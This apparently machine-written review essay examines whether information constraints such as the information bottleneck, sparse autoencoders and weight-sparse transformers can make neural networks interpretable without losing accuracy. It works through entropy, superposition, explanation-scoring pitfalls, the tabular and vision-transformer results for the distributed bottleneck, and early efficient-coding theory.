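# Can information constraints make models interpretable without a capability penalty?

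## What is being limited, what counts as legible, and what counts as a penalty

Interpretability is the study of how a trained machine-learning model gets from its inputs to its outputs. This is hard for neural networks because training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody chooses what any one of them does. A model can therefore perform well while its developers cannot say which facts about the input it used. One proposed remedy is an information constraint, which is a limit or penalty on how many bits a representation inside a model, or a description of a model, may carry. Proponents hope that a constrained model will keep only the distinctions that matter, and that people can then understand them. Sceptics reply that the discarded information was useful, or that a short code can be just as obscure as a long one. Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions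 of what is being limited, what is legible and what is a penalty.

### Measuring information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A variable with four equally likely values a, b, c and d has an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the value.

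Now suppose that a model receives only a message U, which reads "group one" for a or b and "group two" for c or d. Two candidates remain after the message, so 1 bit of uncertainty is left. The reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information, I(X;U) = H(X) − H(X|U), where H(X|U) is the average uncertainty about X once U is known. Here it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, use this example and add that a noisy message can also convey 1 bit in total while leaving each value partly confusable with others. A budget in bits therefore sets how much information gets through without determining which distinctions survive.

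Mutual information is hard to estimate from data, so training methods usually penalise a related quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)], the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code built for Q. The designer fixes a reference distribution over messages and penalises the model for how far each input's message departs from it. If the reference gives each group probability 1/2, then input a, which always produces "group one", has a divergence of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. So does every other input, and the average equals the mutual information exactly. With a poorly chosen reference of 3/4 and 1/4, the average divergence rises to about 1.21 bits, although the message still conveys only 1. The average KL divergence is thus an upper bound on the information the message carries about the input.

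### Representations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and this list is the layer's representation of the input. We can picture the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The layer's width is the number of dimensions. In the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that researchers often test their methods on, the width is 768.

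The word "feature" has two uses. An input feature is something the model receives, such as the hour of the day in a table for predicting bicycle rentals. An internal feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, and its definition is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, as properties people can understand, or as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They objected to the second definition because a model of protein folding might discover a chemical structure for which nobody yet has a concept. They used the third but did not insist on it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the condition that changing a feature must change the behaviour associated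 with it. Most methods also assume that an internal feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which the survey treats as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours,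 and the network has to filter this out. Filtering gets harder as more features are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once. Superposition also produces neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network harder to interpret neuron by neuron. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, because such neurons can also arise where dimensions are not scarce. If superposition is as useful as the toy networks suggest, there is some reason to expect that making a model legible will reduce its capability.

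### Where a limit can sit

A constraint can limit how much information the model receives about each input feature. Murphy and Bassett do this with a distributed information bottleneck, which gives each feature its own noisy channel and lets the rest of the model be arbitrarily complex. Training can also restrict the channels through which the model's parts communicate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) remove nearly all the connections between components while the model trains.

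One can also leave the model unchanged and constrain only a description of it. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a trained model's activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

Limiting a model's inputs or internal channels changes the model, so it can directly lower performance. Limiting a description of the model makes the description less accurate but leaves the model itself unchanged. Performance drops only if someone replaces the model's activations with the description, which researchers do deliberately to measure how much the description misses.

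Some methods in this debate do not limit information in the strict sense. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the developer Guide Labs, describes a model with an added module through which it expresses its predictions partly in terms of labelled concepts. The module constrains what the information means more than how much of it there is, but it is still relevant to whether making a model legible reduces its capability.

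### What a limit can count

Researchers often call a model or a description "sparse" or "compressed" without saying what they have reduced. It may be the number of bits, active units or nonzero weights, or the width of a layer, and reducing one of these can increase another.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, show that fewer active units don't always mean fewer bits. They treat a sparse autoencoder as a code for transmitting activations and measure its description length, the number of bits the message needs. If L₀ entries are active out of a dictionary of D, and each active value takes B bits to write down, the length is at most about L₀(B + log₂ D). The log₂ D term is the number of bits needed to identify each active entry. With B = 7, their GPT-2 example gives the following.

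| Way of writing down GPT-2's activations for one token | Active numbers | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| An ordinary sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

The code with a single active unit is the sparsest of the three but not the shortest. (The paper gives its length as 13,993 bits because it multiplies two terms that its formula adds.) The autoencoder's code is the shortest with either figure, though it has the advantage of being allowed some error. It captures 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact. The one-unit code also would not explain anything, since it amounts to a lookup table. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, make the same point about the limiting case, where an infinitely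 wide autoencoder with one active entry reconstructs everything perfectly but has no structure. They also warn that a larger dictionary loosens the bottleneck even when the number of active entries is fixed. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies this way of counting bits to an image model, where identifying the active units takes more bits than any other part of the code, and more still as the dictionary grows.

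A cap on nonzero weights limits the number of connections but does little to limit how much each remaining connection can carry. In the sparsest transformers that Gao and colleagues trained, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, while the width is free to grow. Some of the resulting features carry information in their magnitude as well as in whether they are on or off, so a full explanation has to cover both. Of the four limits, a limit on width is the most likely to make a model harder to read. A narrow layer holds fewer numbers, but each number can hold many bits, and the toy networks overlap their features when they have too few dimensions.

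### Legibility and its stand-ins

A representation is legible when a person can say correctly what it stands for and predict its effect. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) offers a formal definition. A model is interpretable to a user if, for every input, the model's result translated into human terms matches the answer the user works out from the input translated into human terms. On this definition, legibility depends on the user and comes in degrees, since the two answers may match on only some inputs. Checking this directly is impossible in any realistic case, because even a 10-by-10 image of black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

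Researchers therefore measure something easier, and the most direct substitute is a test on people. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested whether people could pick out the one text sample that does not activate a given dictionary entry from among samples that do. They were right 65% of the time on average over 56 entries, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the entries and below 30% for one in seven. Success on this test shows that people can see a pattern, but not that they can name it or predict how the entry affects the output.

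Human tests are slow, so most studies rely on automated explanation scores. One language model describes an internal feature, and another tries to use the description to predict where the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines the usual variants. In simulation, the second model predicts the feature's activation on each token, or fragment of text. In detection, it picks out the passages on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it judges which tokens within a passage are responsible for the activation.

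These scores are easy to compute but unreliable. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic problem in stored fuzzing data for 500 GPT-2 features. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanation. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880 if the marks on negative examples were placed at random. There is also little sign that the language models used this rule. Still, a high score on such data is poor evidence that an explanation is good. Chen recommends reporting how well the best explanation-free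 rule does on the same items and checking that shuffling the explanations ruins the score. One scorer passed the shuffling check on ordinary text, with a simulation correlation of 0.331 for the right explanations and 0.013 for shuffled ones.

Circuit size can be measured without grading an explanation. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in Python code, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they deleted parts of the model until only the smallest circuit that still performed adequately remained, then averaged the number of connections left across tasks. Circuits in weight-sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of comparable quality. The researchers call size "only a proxy", and they also interpreted three circuits by hand, spending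 about a day on each.

That manual work led to a test by intervention and prediction. One circuit counted open brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text, which implied that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models. Barez and colleagues describe more routine tests, which measure how much of a behaviour disappears when one disables a component, how much survives when one disables everything else, and whether unrelated behaviours stay intact. These tests establish that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's computation, but they do not by themselves make it legible, because a component can be indispensable even if nobody knows what it represents.

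### Three ways to price a constraint

A capability penalty is the performance lost because of a constraint, or the extra compute needed to recover it. Researchers can measure this by training constrained and unconstrained models on the same budget and comparing their accuracy or loss (the prediction error that training reduces). Madsen and colleagues do this across a thousandfold range of compute, but a gap in loss is hard to judge by eye.

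The gap in loss is easier to judge when converted into the amount of training compute an unconstrained model would need to reach the same loss. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest autoencoder, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The customary measure, "loss recovered", was 98.2%. That figure makes the penalty look small because the measure's zero point is a model with the activations blanked out, and almost anything looks good by comparison.

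When a constraint can be adjusted, accuracy should also be measured at the budget where people can actually read the model. Murphy and Bassett report an error of 38.0 in predicting bicycle rentals, close to the best unconstrained method. At 4 bits, where the model makes few enough distinctions to list, it does about as well as a simpler additive model with an error of 99.9. Both results are correct, but only the 4-bit result shows the capability penalty when the model is most readable.

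Researchers disagree about whether information constraints can make models interpretable without a capability penalty. Murphy and Bassett hold that there need be no penalty, because their constraint limits information without limiting the model's complexity. Proponents of efficient coding expect economical codes to be meaningful, so a good constraint would help both legibility and performance. Madsen and colleagues find a small penalty that stays constant with scale, while Gao and colleagues find that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models of similar ability. Ayonrinde and colleagues favour short descriptions but argue that brevity is not enough, because people can read a code only if they can understand each of its features separately.

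## Limit information about each input and leave the model complex

The usual way to make a model interpretable is to restrict how it combines input features. An additive model computes a separate effect for each feature and adds the effects together, so a person can plot and read each one. Such a model cannot learn that one feature changes the effect of another, for instance that warm weather brings out weekend cyclists but makes little difference to commuters. Murphy and Bassett argue that this restriction is unnecessary, because a model can combine features in any way and remain interpretable if training penalizes it for the information it uses about each feature. They state the strongest form of the no-penalty view when they list among the method's strengths that it "gains interpretability without sacrificing predictive accuracy".

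The method modifies an older one called the information bottleneck, which balances how much information a message carries about the input against how well it predicts the output.

### Relevance defined by what one wants to predict

Lossy compression discards details, and someone has to choose which ones. In rate-distortion theory, the standard mathematics of the subject, the designer supplies a distortion function that scores how bad each error is, and the theory gives the fewest bits that keep the average score below a chosen level. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) objected in *The information bottleneck method* that choosing this function already amounts to choosing the features that matter, and that usually nobody knows which those are. In their main example, speech, a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so one can discard most of the signal without losing a word. But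 someone who wants to identify the speaker needs parts of the signal that the transcript leaves out.

Their solution was to let a second variable, Y, define what is relevant. Given an input X, the information bottleneck looks for a message U that says little about X overall but a lot about Y. It minimises

I(U;X) − β I(U;Y),

where β sets how much the second term counts. At β = 0 the best message is the same for every input, and as β grows the message becomes arbitrarily detailed. Tishby and colleagues proved that the best message satisfies

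p(u|x) = [p(u)/Z] · exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|u))),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. An input x is therefore likely to receive message u when the two lead to similar predictions about Y. Inputs that predict the same outcome end up sharing a message, however different they look. Nobody chose the KL divergence D as the distortion function here, since it follows from the objective itself.

This result is a large part of the method's appeal for interpretability, because only the distinctions that matter for the outcome survive. But the formula doesn't measure whether people can understand those distinctions, and a distinction can be useful for prediction without matching any concept people have.

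### A version that neural networks can train on

The original algorithm needs the joint probabilities of X and Y, which makes it impractical for inputs such as images. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both mutual-information terms with bounds that a neural network can compute. The method maximises I(U;Y) − β I(U;X). A larger β therefore means a tighter limit on information about the input, the reverse of the 1999 convention. The rest of this account follows the later convention.

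The first part of the network is a noisy encoder. For each input x, it computes the mean μ(x) and width σ(x) of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and draws the message at random from it. The noise is essential because a noiseless real number could carry unlimited information in its digits. The network calculates the message as u = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, where ε is random noise that does not depend on the network's weights. The message then varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient-based training still works.

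The next step is to put a price on the message. Alemi and colleagues use the upper bound on I(U;X) that comes from a fixed reference, which is the average KL divergence between p(u|x), the distribution of messages for one input, and the reference r(u). They choose a Gaussian with mean 0 and width 1 for r(u). If p(u) is the distribution of messages for all inputs taken together, the average divergence equals

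I(U;X) + D(p(u)‖r(u)).

The second term is never negative, and it is the amount by which the price overstates the information. For each dimension of the message, the cost of an input is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

An input with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no information penalty, because its messages are distributed exactly like the reference. Changing μ to 2 and σ to 0.1 raises the penalty to about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits, and makes the input much easier to tell apart from others.

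The prediction term needs a bound in the opposite direction. I(U;Y) depends on p(y|u), the true probability of each outcome given the message, which is also too costly to compute. A second network, the decoder, supplies an approximation q(y|u). The divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's cannot be negative either, which gives

I(U;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|u)],

where E is an average over the data and the noise. The entropy H(Y) is a fixed property of the outcomes, so training can ignore it. What remains is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the correct answer, which most classifiers maximise anyway. Combining the two bounds gives a loss to minimise:

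E[−log q(y|u)] + β E[D(p(u|x)‖r(u))].

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss and the second is the charge for information. β acts as an exchange rate between them. At β = 0.01, another nat about the input is worth conveying only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than 0.01 nats. At β = 0 information is free, and Alemi and colleagues observed that the noise then shrinks until the network is almost deterministic. When β is very large, every input produces the same noise and the decoder can only guess. (The β-VAE, a generative model that some researchers use to look for meaningful factors in images, has the same penalty.)

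### Early gains in accuracy

Alemi and colleagues were mainly interested in the bottleneck as a regulariser, a way to discourage a network from memorising its training examples. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their baseline network misclassified 1.38% of test images and the bottlenecked network 1.13%. The best competing regulariser reached 1.17%. Errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. By then the message carried less than the log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

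They also tested ImageNet, about a million photographs in a thousand categories. They froze a trained image network up to its second-to-last layer and trained a new classifier on top. Accuracy was 80.12% with a bottleneck of about 45 bits per image, but only 78.87% with β = 0, when the message carried more than 10,000 bits. An attack designed to make the classifier label photographs "soccer ball" succeeded on all 30 test images without the bottleneck and on 17 with it.

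These results are good evidence that a network can discard information without losing accuracy. However, the improvement was over the researchers' own baselines. The original network's classifier scored 80.4%, slightly more than the bottlenecked one. Alemi and colleagues attributed the gap to their settings or too little training. They also did not try to interpret the 45 bits, which the network spread over 1,024 noisy numbers. Nine years later, in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) wrote that theoretical ambiguities and the difficulty of estimating information accurately still limited the bottleneck's practical use.

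### Why a single bottleneck stays opaque

Suppose a bank's model compresses fifty facts about a loan applicant into one bit. No useful message could be shorter, but the bit could depend on any combination of the fifty facts. The calculation that produces it can still be complex because the limit applies only to the length of the message.

Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, trace the problem to the bottleneck's position. Because it comes after the network has processed the complete input, the message can involve arbitrarily complex relationships between parts of the input without increasing the information penalty. They add that when the input almost completely determines the output, tightening a single bottleneck often only makes the same detailed representation noisier.

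Murphy and Bassett illustrate this with the *Mona Lisa*, training a network to predict the colour at each position in the painting. With one bottleneck on position as a whole, the picture degrades as β rises, but in a way that reveals little. With separate bottlenecks on horizontal and vertical position, the picture turns into progressively coarser blocks of colour, and information about vertical position lasts longest. Vertical position therefore explains more of the painting's colour than horizontal position does. They also split position into projections along six axes, and into distances from four points, and each split produced a different series of approximations.

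The analyst's choice of how to divide the input determines what the method can reveal. In a table of hospital data, the columns already have names such as "age" and "temperature", so a person learns something definite from the fact that the model uses 2 bits of information about age. Individual pixels have no such names, and the distributed method does not make obscure inputs meaningful. How well people can understand its results therefore depends heavily on whether they already understand the input features.

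### One bottleneck for each input feature

Information theorists developed the distributed information bottleneck for a communication problem. Several sources, such as video cameras, each compress their own signal without knowing what the others recorded, and a central decoder has to predict something from all the messages. Murphy and Bassett treat the input features as the sources. Each feature xᵢ has its own encoder, message uᵢ and charge, and the loss becomes

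E[−log q(y|u₁, …, uₙ)] + β Σᵢ E[D(p(uᵢ|xᵢ)‖r(uᵢ))].

Because each encoder receives only one feature, the message about the hour of the day can contain nothing except information about the hour. The features first interact in the decoder, which can be a neural network of any size. On their project page, *Where is the information in data?*, Murphy and Bassett summarise the scheme by saying that "the model has to pay for every bit". (Researchers have placed similar charges elsewhere, as in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which penalises information in a layer of labelled concepts.)

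A single training run covers the whole range of information budgets. In the tabular experiments, β starts at 0.00002, so the network can learn the relationship with almost no constraint. It then rises steadily on a logarithmic scale to 2, by which point no information gets through. During the run, Murphy and Bassett record the error and the number of bits the model uses about each feature. On one ordinary graphics card, a run took a couple of minutes for the bicycle data and about two hours for their largest dataset, so the method takes little extra compute, at least for models of this size.

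In their paper on complex systems, Murphy and Bassett checked whether the bits go to the right inputs by building a Boolean circuit with a known answer. The circuit had ten binary inputs and one binary output, and they trained the network only on examples of the circuit's behaviour. As β rose, the network dropped some inputs before others, and the last one left was the input that passed through the fewest logic gates on its way to the output. They then measured how informative each possible subset of inputs was, and found that every subset the sweep had selected was the most informative of its size. This is strong evidence for the method in a small circuit, where every subset can be checked, but it does not guarantee the same success with 136 noisy features.

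The number of bits per feature measures how much information the model receives about that feature. To show which values the model can distinguish, Murphy and Bassett draw a matrix for each feature, with one row and one column for every value. Each cell compares the message distributions for two values using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation whose means are d standard deviations apart, the coefficient is exp(−d²/8). A separation of one standard deviation gives 0.88, so the decoder can barely tell the two values apart, and a separation of six gives 0.01.

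If the coefficient for two values in one of these matrices is 1, the prediction cannot depend on which of the two occurred, because the decoder receives the same messages either way. The matrices are unusually trustworthy on this point because it follows from how the model works, not from a separate explanation that could be unfaithful. When two values are distinguishable, the decoder can treat them differently but might not.

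### The bicycle model at four budgets

Murphy and Bassett's main worked example predicts the number of bicycles rented from 12 features of the date, time and weather. The data are rental counts from the Capital Bikeshare system in 2011 and 2012, with weather and season, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013) page. The error below is the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a miss and gives large misses more weight. The second column gives the number of equally likely groups that a message of that length could distinguish.

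| Budget | Groups | What the model can distinguish | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 4 | Commuting times, the middle of the night and other hours; to some extent, hot from cold | Above 100 |
| 4 bits | 16 | Also working days from days off, and the morning commute from the evening one | About 100 |
| 8 bits | 256 | Nearly every hour; finer differences in temperature; winter from the warmer seasons | Below 100 |
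| 16 bits | 65,536 | The same features in more detail | Lower again, towards the best result of 38.0 |

The 2-bit model is easy to describe and its distinctions make sense. It uses no information about the season or whether people are at work, and it treats the morning and evening rush as the same. Each larger budget adds distinctions that a person could have predicted and might want to check. An additive model of the same data produced a similar three-way division of the day, which suggests that the pattern is in the data and not an artifact of one method.

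Murphy and Bassett say that a few bits, mostly about the hour, provide most of the full model's performance. A few bits may well close most of the gap between a model given no information about the inputs and the full model, but at 4 bits the typical error is still about 2.6 times as large as the lowest the method achieves. Bicycle rentals are also a favourable case. Predicting deaths in intensive care from 17 measurements, or classifying mice from the levels of 77 proteins, required information from many features at once.

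The matrices also don't give readers the ability to predict an effect, which is half of what legibility requires. They show that the 2-bit model separates night from rush hour, but not which has more rentals or whether the effect of temperature changes with the hour. Murphy and Bassett acknowledge that they are "unable to say how this information was used for prediction", and they describe this as a tradeoff for letting the model be complex. They warn that readers can easily over-interpret the matrices and recommend using the method alongside others that do show effects.

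When the budget is so small that a model can tell only a few kinds of hour apart, a person can partly remedy this by feeding it an example of each kind and listing its predictions. By 16 bits there may be tens of thousands of kinds, and the list is too long to be useful. A person can therefore work out how the model uses its information mainly at budgets where its predictions are poor.

Additive models show effects directly, but those effects can be misleading. On the bicycle data, one such model gave temperature and apparent temperature contradictory effects. Murphy and Bassett suggest that the model was compensating for interactions it could not represent. A plot of the wrong relationship explains little even if it is clear, which is a good argument for constraining information instead of complexity.

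### Accuracy on five datasets

Murphy and Bassett compared their method with five others. The neural additive model (NAM) and NODE-GAM allow no interactions between features, while NODE-GA²M allows interactions between pairs. LassoNet allows any interaction but gradually removes whole features from the model. NODE, an ensemble of decision trees that trains like a neural network, has no interpretability constraint and is the black-box comparison.

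The tasks were to predict bicycle rentals, wine quality ratings, deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-II, with 17 features, and MIMIC-III, with 57) and the relevance of search results (Microsoft, with 136 features). Results for the two hospital datasets are given as AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so higher is better. The other results are errors, so lower is better.

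| Method | Bikeshare (error) | Wine (error) | MIMIC-II (AUC, %) | MIMIC-III (AUC, %) | Microsoft (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 99.9 | 0.71 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 0.5908 |
| NODE-GAM | 100.7 | 0.71 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.5821 |
| NODE-GA²M | 49.8 | 0.67 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 0.5618 |
| LassoNet | 46.0 | 0.68 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 0.5667 |
| NODE | 36.2 | 0.64 | 84.3 | **82.8** | **0.5570** |
| Distributed bottleneck | 38.0 | **0.62** | **84.9** | 80.2 | 0.5790 |

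The distributed bottleneck has the best score on Wine and MIMIC-II, though its lead on MIMIC-II is well within the reported margins of about one point either way. On Bikeshare it trails NODE by 1.8, but the reported ranges overlap (38.0 ± 1.1 against 36.2 ± 1.9). It does clearly worse on Microsoft and MIMIC-III. On Microsoft its error is about 4% higher than NODE's, and both LassoNet and the pairwise model also beat it. On MIMIC-III it trails NODE by 2.6 points and scores below the two additive models, although it can represent interactions that they cannot. Murphy and Bassett describe the performance on several datasets as "only middling".

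These gaps don't isolate the effect of the information constraint, because NODE is a different kind of model and the comparison does not include the same network trained without bottlenecks. The poor results could come from the network's design or tuning. Murphy and Bassett correctly point out that the method could in principle match any black box as β approaches zero, since the user is free to choose the networks before and after the bottlenecks. However, the models they trained fell clearly short of black-box performance on two of the five datasets.

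*XNNTab* (2025) later took a different approach to tabular data. It describes a network that uses a sparse autoencoder to turn its internal features into decision rules, and reports performance comparable to black boxes on several datasets. However, with many learned features, each prediction involves many active ones, which makes the model harder to interpret.

### Bottlenecks inside a vision transformer

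The distributed method suits tables with named columns well. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) applies the idea inside an image model, whose parts have no labels. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called its residual stream. Most of its processing handles each patch separately. Patches exchange information only through attention heads, each of which draws on the whole image to update a patch's stream.

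Murphy placed a bottleneck on the output of every attention head, just before the update reaches the residual stream. The model was small, with 36 bottlenecks across 12 layers of three heads each. The training loss sums the information penalties for all heads and patches, so it penalizes communication between patches but not the processing of each patch. Other researchers insert bottlenecks into a trained model to explain its predictions. Murphy preferred to train the model with them, because a trained model may behave differently under noise that was absent from its training.

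The task was to classify photographs into 100 categories. A model without attention, in which patches never communicate, was right 69.2% of the time, and an unmodified transformer was right 78.2% of the time, so communication between patches adds nine percentage points. Allowing about one nat of information for every ten patches adds 1 to 2 points, and allowing about one nat per patch adds roughly 2 more. That brings accuracy to around 72% or 73%, still 5 or 6 points below the unmodified model. Over much of the range, accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the information, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the information by the same factor.

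Even at β = 0, where training doesn't penalize information or push the model to be readable, the bottlenecked model stays about one point below the unmodified one. Murphy attributes this to the bottleneck machinery, since every update still has to pass through a noisy encoder and a decoder. The gap is a small capability penalty, measured this time against the same architecture.

At high β, the models become simple enough to study head by head. Murphy counts a head as active if it sends more than 0.01 nats about at least one patch. One head is active at β = 10, four at β = 4, 14 at β = 1, and all 36 at β = 0.01.

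The single head at β = 10 seemed to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. Murphy tested this by taking random patches and pasting 4, 16 or 64 copies of each elsewhere in the same image. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies grew. A head that seemed to respond to repetition appeared in all three models trained from different random starting points. This goes beyond the tabular matrices, because Murphy formed a hypothesis about what a message stands for and confirmed it by intervening. The finding is about what triggers the message, and it leaves open how the message then changes the classification.

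### Whether one model can be both accurate and easy to read

In both experiments, the easiest models to read are among the least accurate. The bicycle model is easy to describe at 2 or 4 bits, but its error there is far above its lowest. As the budget grows, most of the matrices approach a diagonal, which means the model can distinguish every value from every other. Such a matrix is easy to read, but a reader learns almost nothing from it, since any black box with access to the same column could produce the same matrix. The vision transformer shows the same pattern, and Murphy describes a "wide gap" between the sparse circuits a person can study and the dense communication in models that approach full accuracy.

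The no-penalty claim can therefore mean two things. The first is that nothing in the method rules out an accurate model, because the user can always loosen the limit. The evidence roughly supports this, apart from the one-point loss in the transformer and the unexplained shortfalls on two tables. The second is that a single model can be both fully accurate and easy to read, which neither experiment demonstrates.

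Murphy and Bassett would reject the second meaning as the right test. They say that people should interpret the whole family of models along the sweep. Because people can hold only a few things in mind at once, they should start with a rough approximation and add detail gradually, as they might with any complicated subject. On this view, the 4-bit model is a step towards understanding the accurate one and does not need to be accurate itself.

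This works only if what a person learns from a tight model remains true of looser ones. It did in the Boolean circuit, where the inputs that lasted longest were the most informative. The bicycle models are also encouraging, because each looser model seems to refine the distinctions made by the one before. The transformer gives less reason for confidence. Murphy measured how much information the heads of different models share, and found the repetition signal again at β = 4 and β = 1, though more weakly. Otherwise, the four heads at β = 4 had few strong counterparts among the 14 at β = 1. Murphy also had to train a separate model for each value of β, which takes a lot of compute, and an explanation of one model may not apply to another.

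How much this matters depends on the purpose. Murphy and Bassett developed the method largely for science, where the aim is to understand a relationship in the world. In one application, they looked for the parts of a glass's structure that predict where it will rearrange under stress. A scientist can learn a great deal from a rough model and then discard it. But a hospital that wants to know why its own system gave a patient a high risk score needs an explanation of the model it actually uses. If that model runs at full accuracy, the hospital can use the distributed bottleneck to learn which measurements the model can distinguish, but very little about what the model does with them.

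## Efficient coding: the case that economical codes are meaningful codes

The distributed bottleneck makes a model readable mainly when the budget is small and the predictions are poor. Efficient coding, a hypothesis from neuroscience, gives some reason to hope for better. It holds that sensory systems represent the world as economically as their biology allows. Its supporters argue that a system can economise only by finding regularities in its input, such as the edges of objects, so its parts should come to represent those regularities. If the same holds for artificial networks, a well-chosen constraint could make a model both better and easier to read. The theory has had successes, but most come from economising on nerve impulses or energy while keeping the information, whereas an information constraint removes information.

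### Redundancy in pictures and nerve signals

*Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (Attneave, 1954) divided a simple picture of an ink bottle on a desk into 4,000 cells. People guessed whether each cell in turn was black, white or brown, until they were right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but six people each made between 13 and 26. They made errors mainly at outlines and corners, because elsewhere they could predict the next cell from the earlier ones. Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits, out of a possible 6,340 for a picture of that size.

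Attneave found that the most informative parts of an outline were also the ones people treated as important. When he asked 80 people to represent outline shapes with ten dots each, they mostly put the dots where the outline bent most sharply. He also drew a recognisable sleeping cat by joining 38 such points with straight lines. He concluded that a major function of perception is to remove some of the redundancy, or predictability, in what reaches the senses and describe the rest economically.

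Another of Attneave's pictures shows that an image can contain many bits but little meaning. It is a grid of 19,600 cells, each black or white at random, so it carries 19,600 bits, more than a hundred times as many as the ink bottle. People see only an even texture. Swapping it for a different random grid would change about half the cells, but hardly anyone would notice.

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the physiologist Barlow (1961) hypothesised that sensory relays, where one set of nerve fibres passes signals to another, recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. Barlow defined redundancy as the unused share of a channel's capacity, 1 − H/C, where H is the rate at which messages carry information and C is the highest rate the channel allows. Barlow's simplified model has no noise, and a fibre either sends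 an impulse or stays silent in each brief interval. The relay can then reduce redundancy only by sending fewer impulses on average, which it does by giving the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest impulses.

In Barlow's example, two input fibres, A and B, both fire rarely, and B almost never fires without A. The relay has two output fibres, X and Y. The counts below are invented to fit that description.

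| Input | Times in 1,000 intervals | Impulses before | Output | Impulses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 900 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A alone | 50 | 50 | X alone | 50 |
| A and B | 49 | 98 | Y alone | 49 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | X and Y | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 149 | | 101 |

The new code uses about a third fewer impulses and loses no information, since each input still has its own output. Y fires whenever B did. X fires when A and B differ, and Barlow pointed out that nobody could understand X from its response to either input alone. He therefore predicted that the outputs of an economical code may correspond to rather complex features of the input. A unit like X has a definite meaning, but a person might not think to look for it.

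### How noise changes the best code

Real nerve signals are noisy, and some redundancy helps separate signal from noise. In *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, Atick and Redlich (1990) extended the hypothesis to noisy signals. Without noise, their theory is equivalent to Barlow's, but with noise it leads to very different codes.

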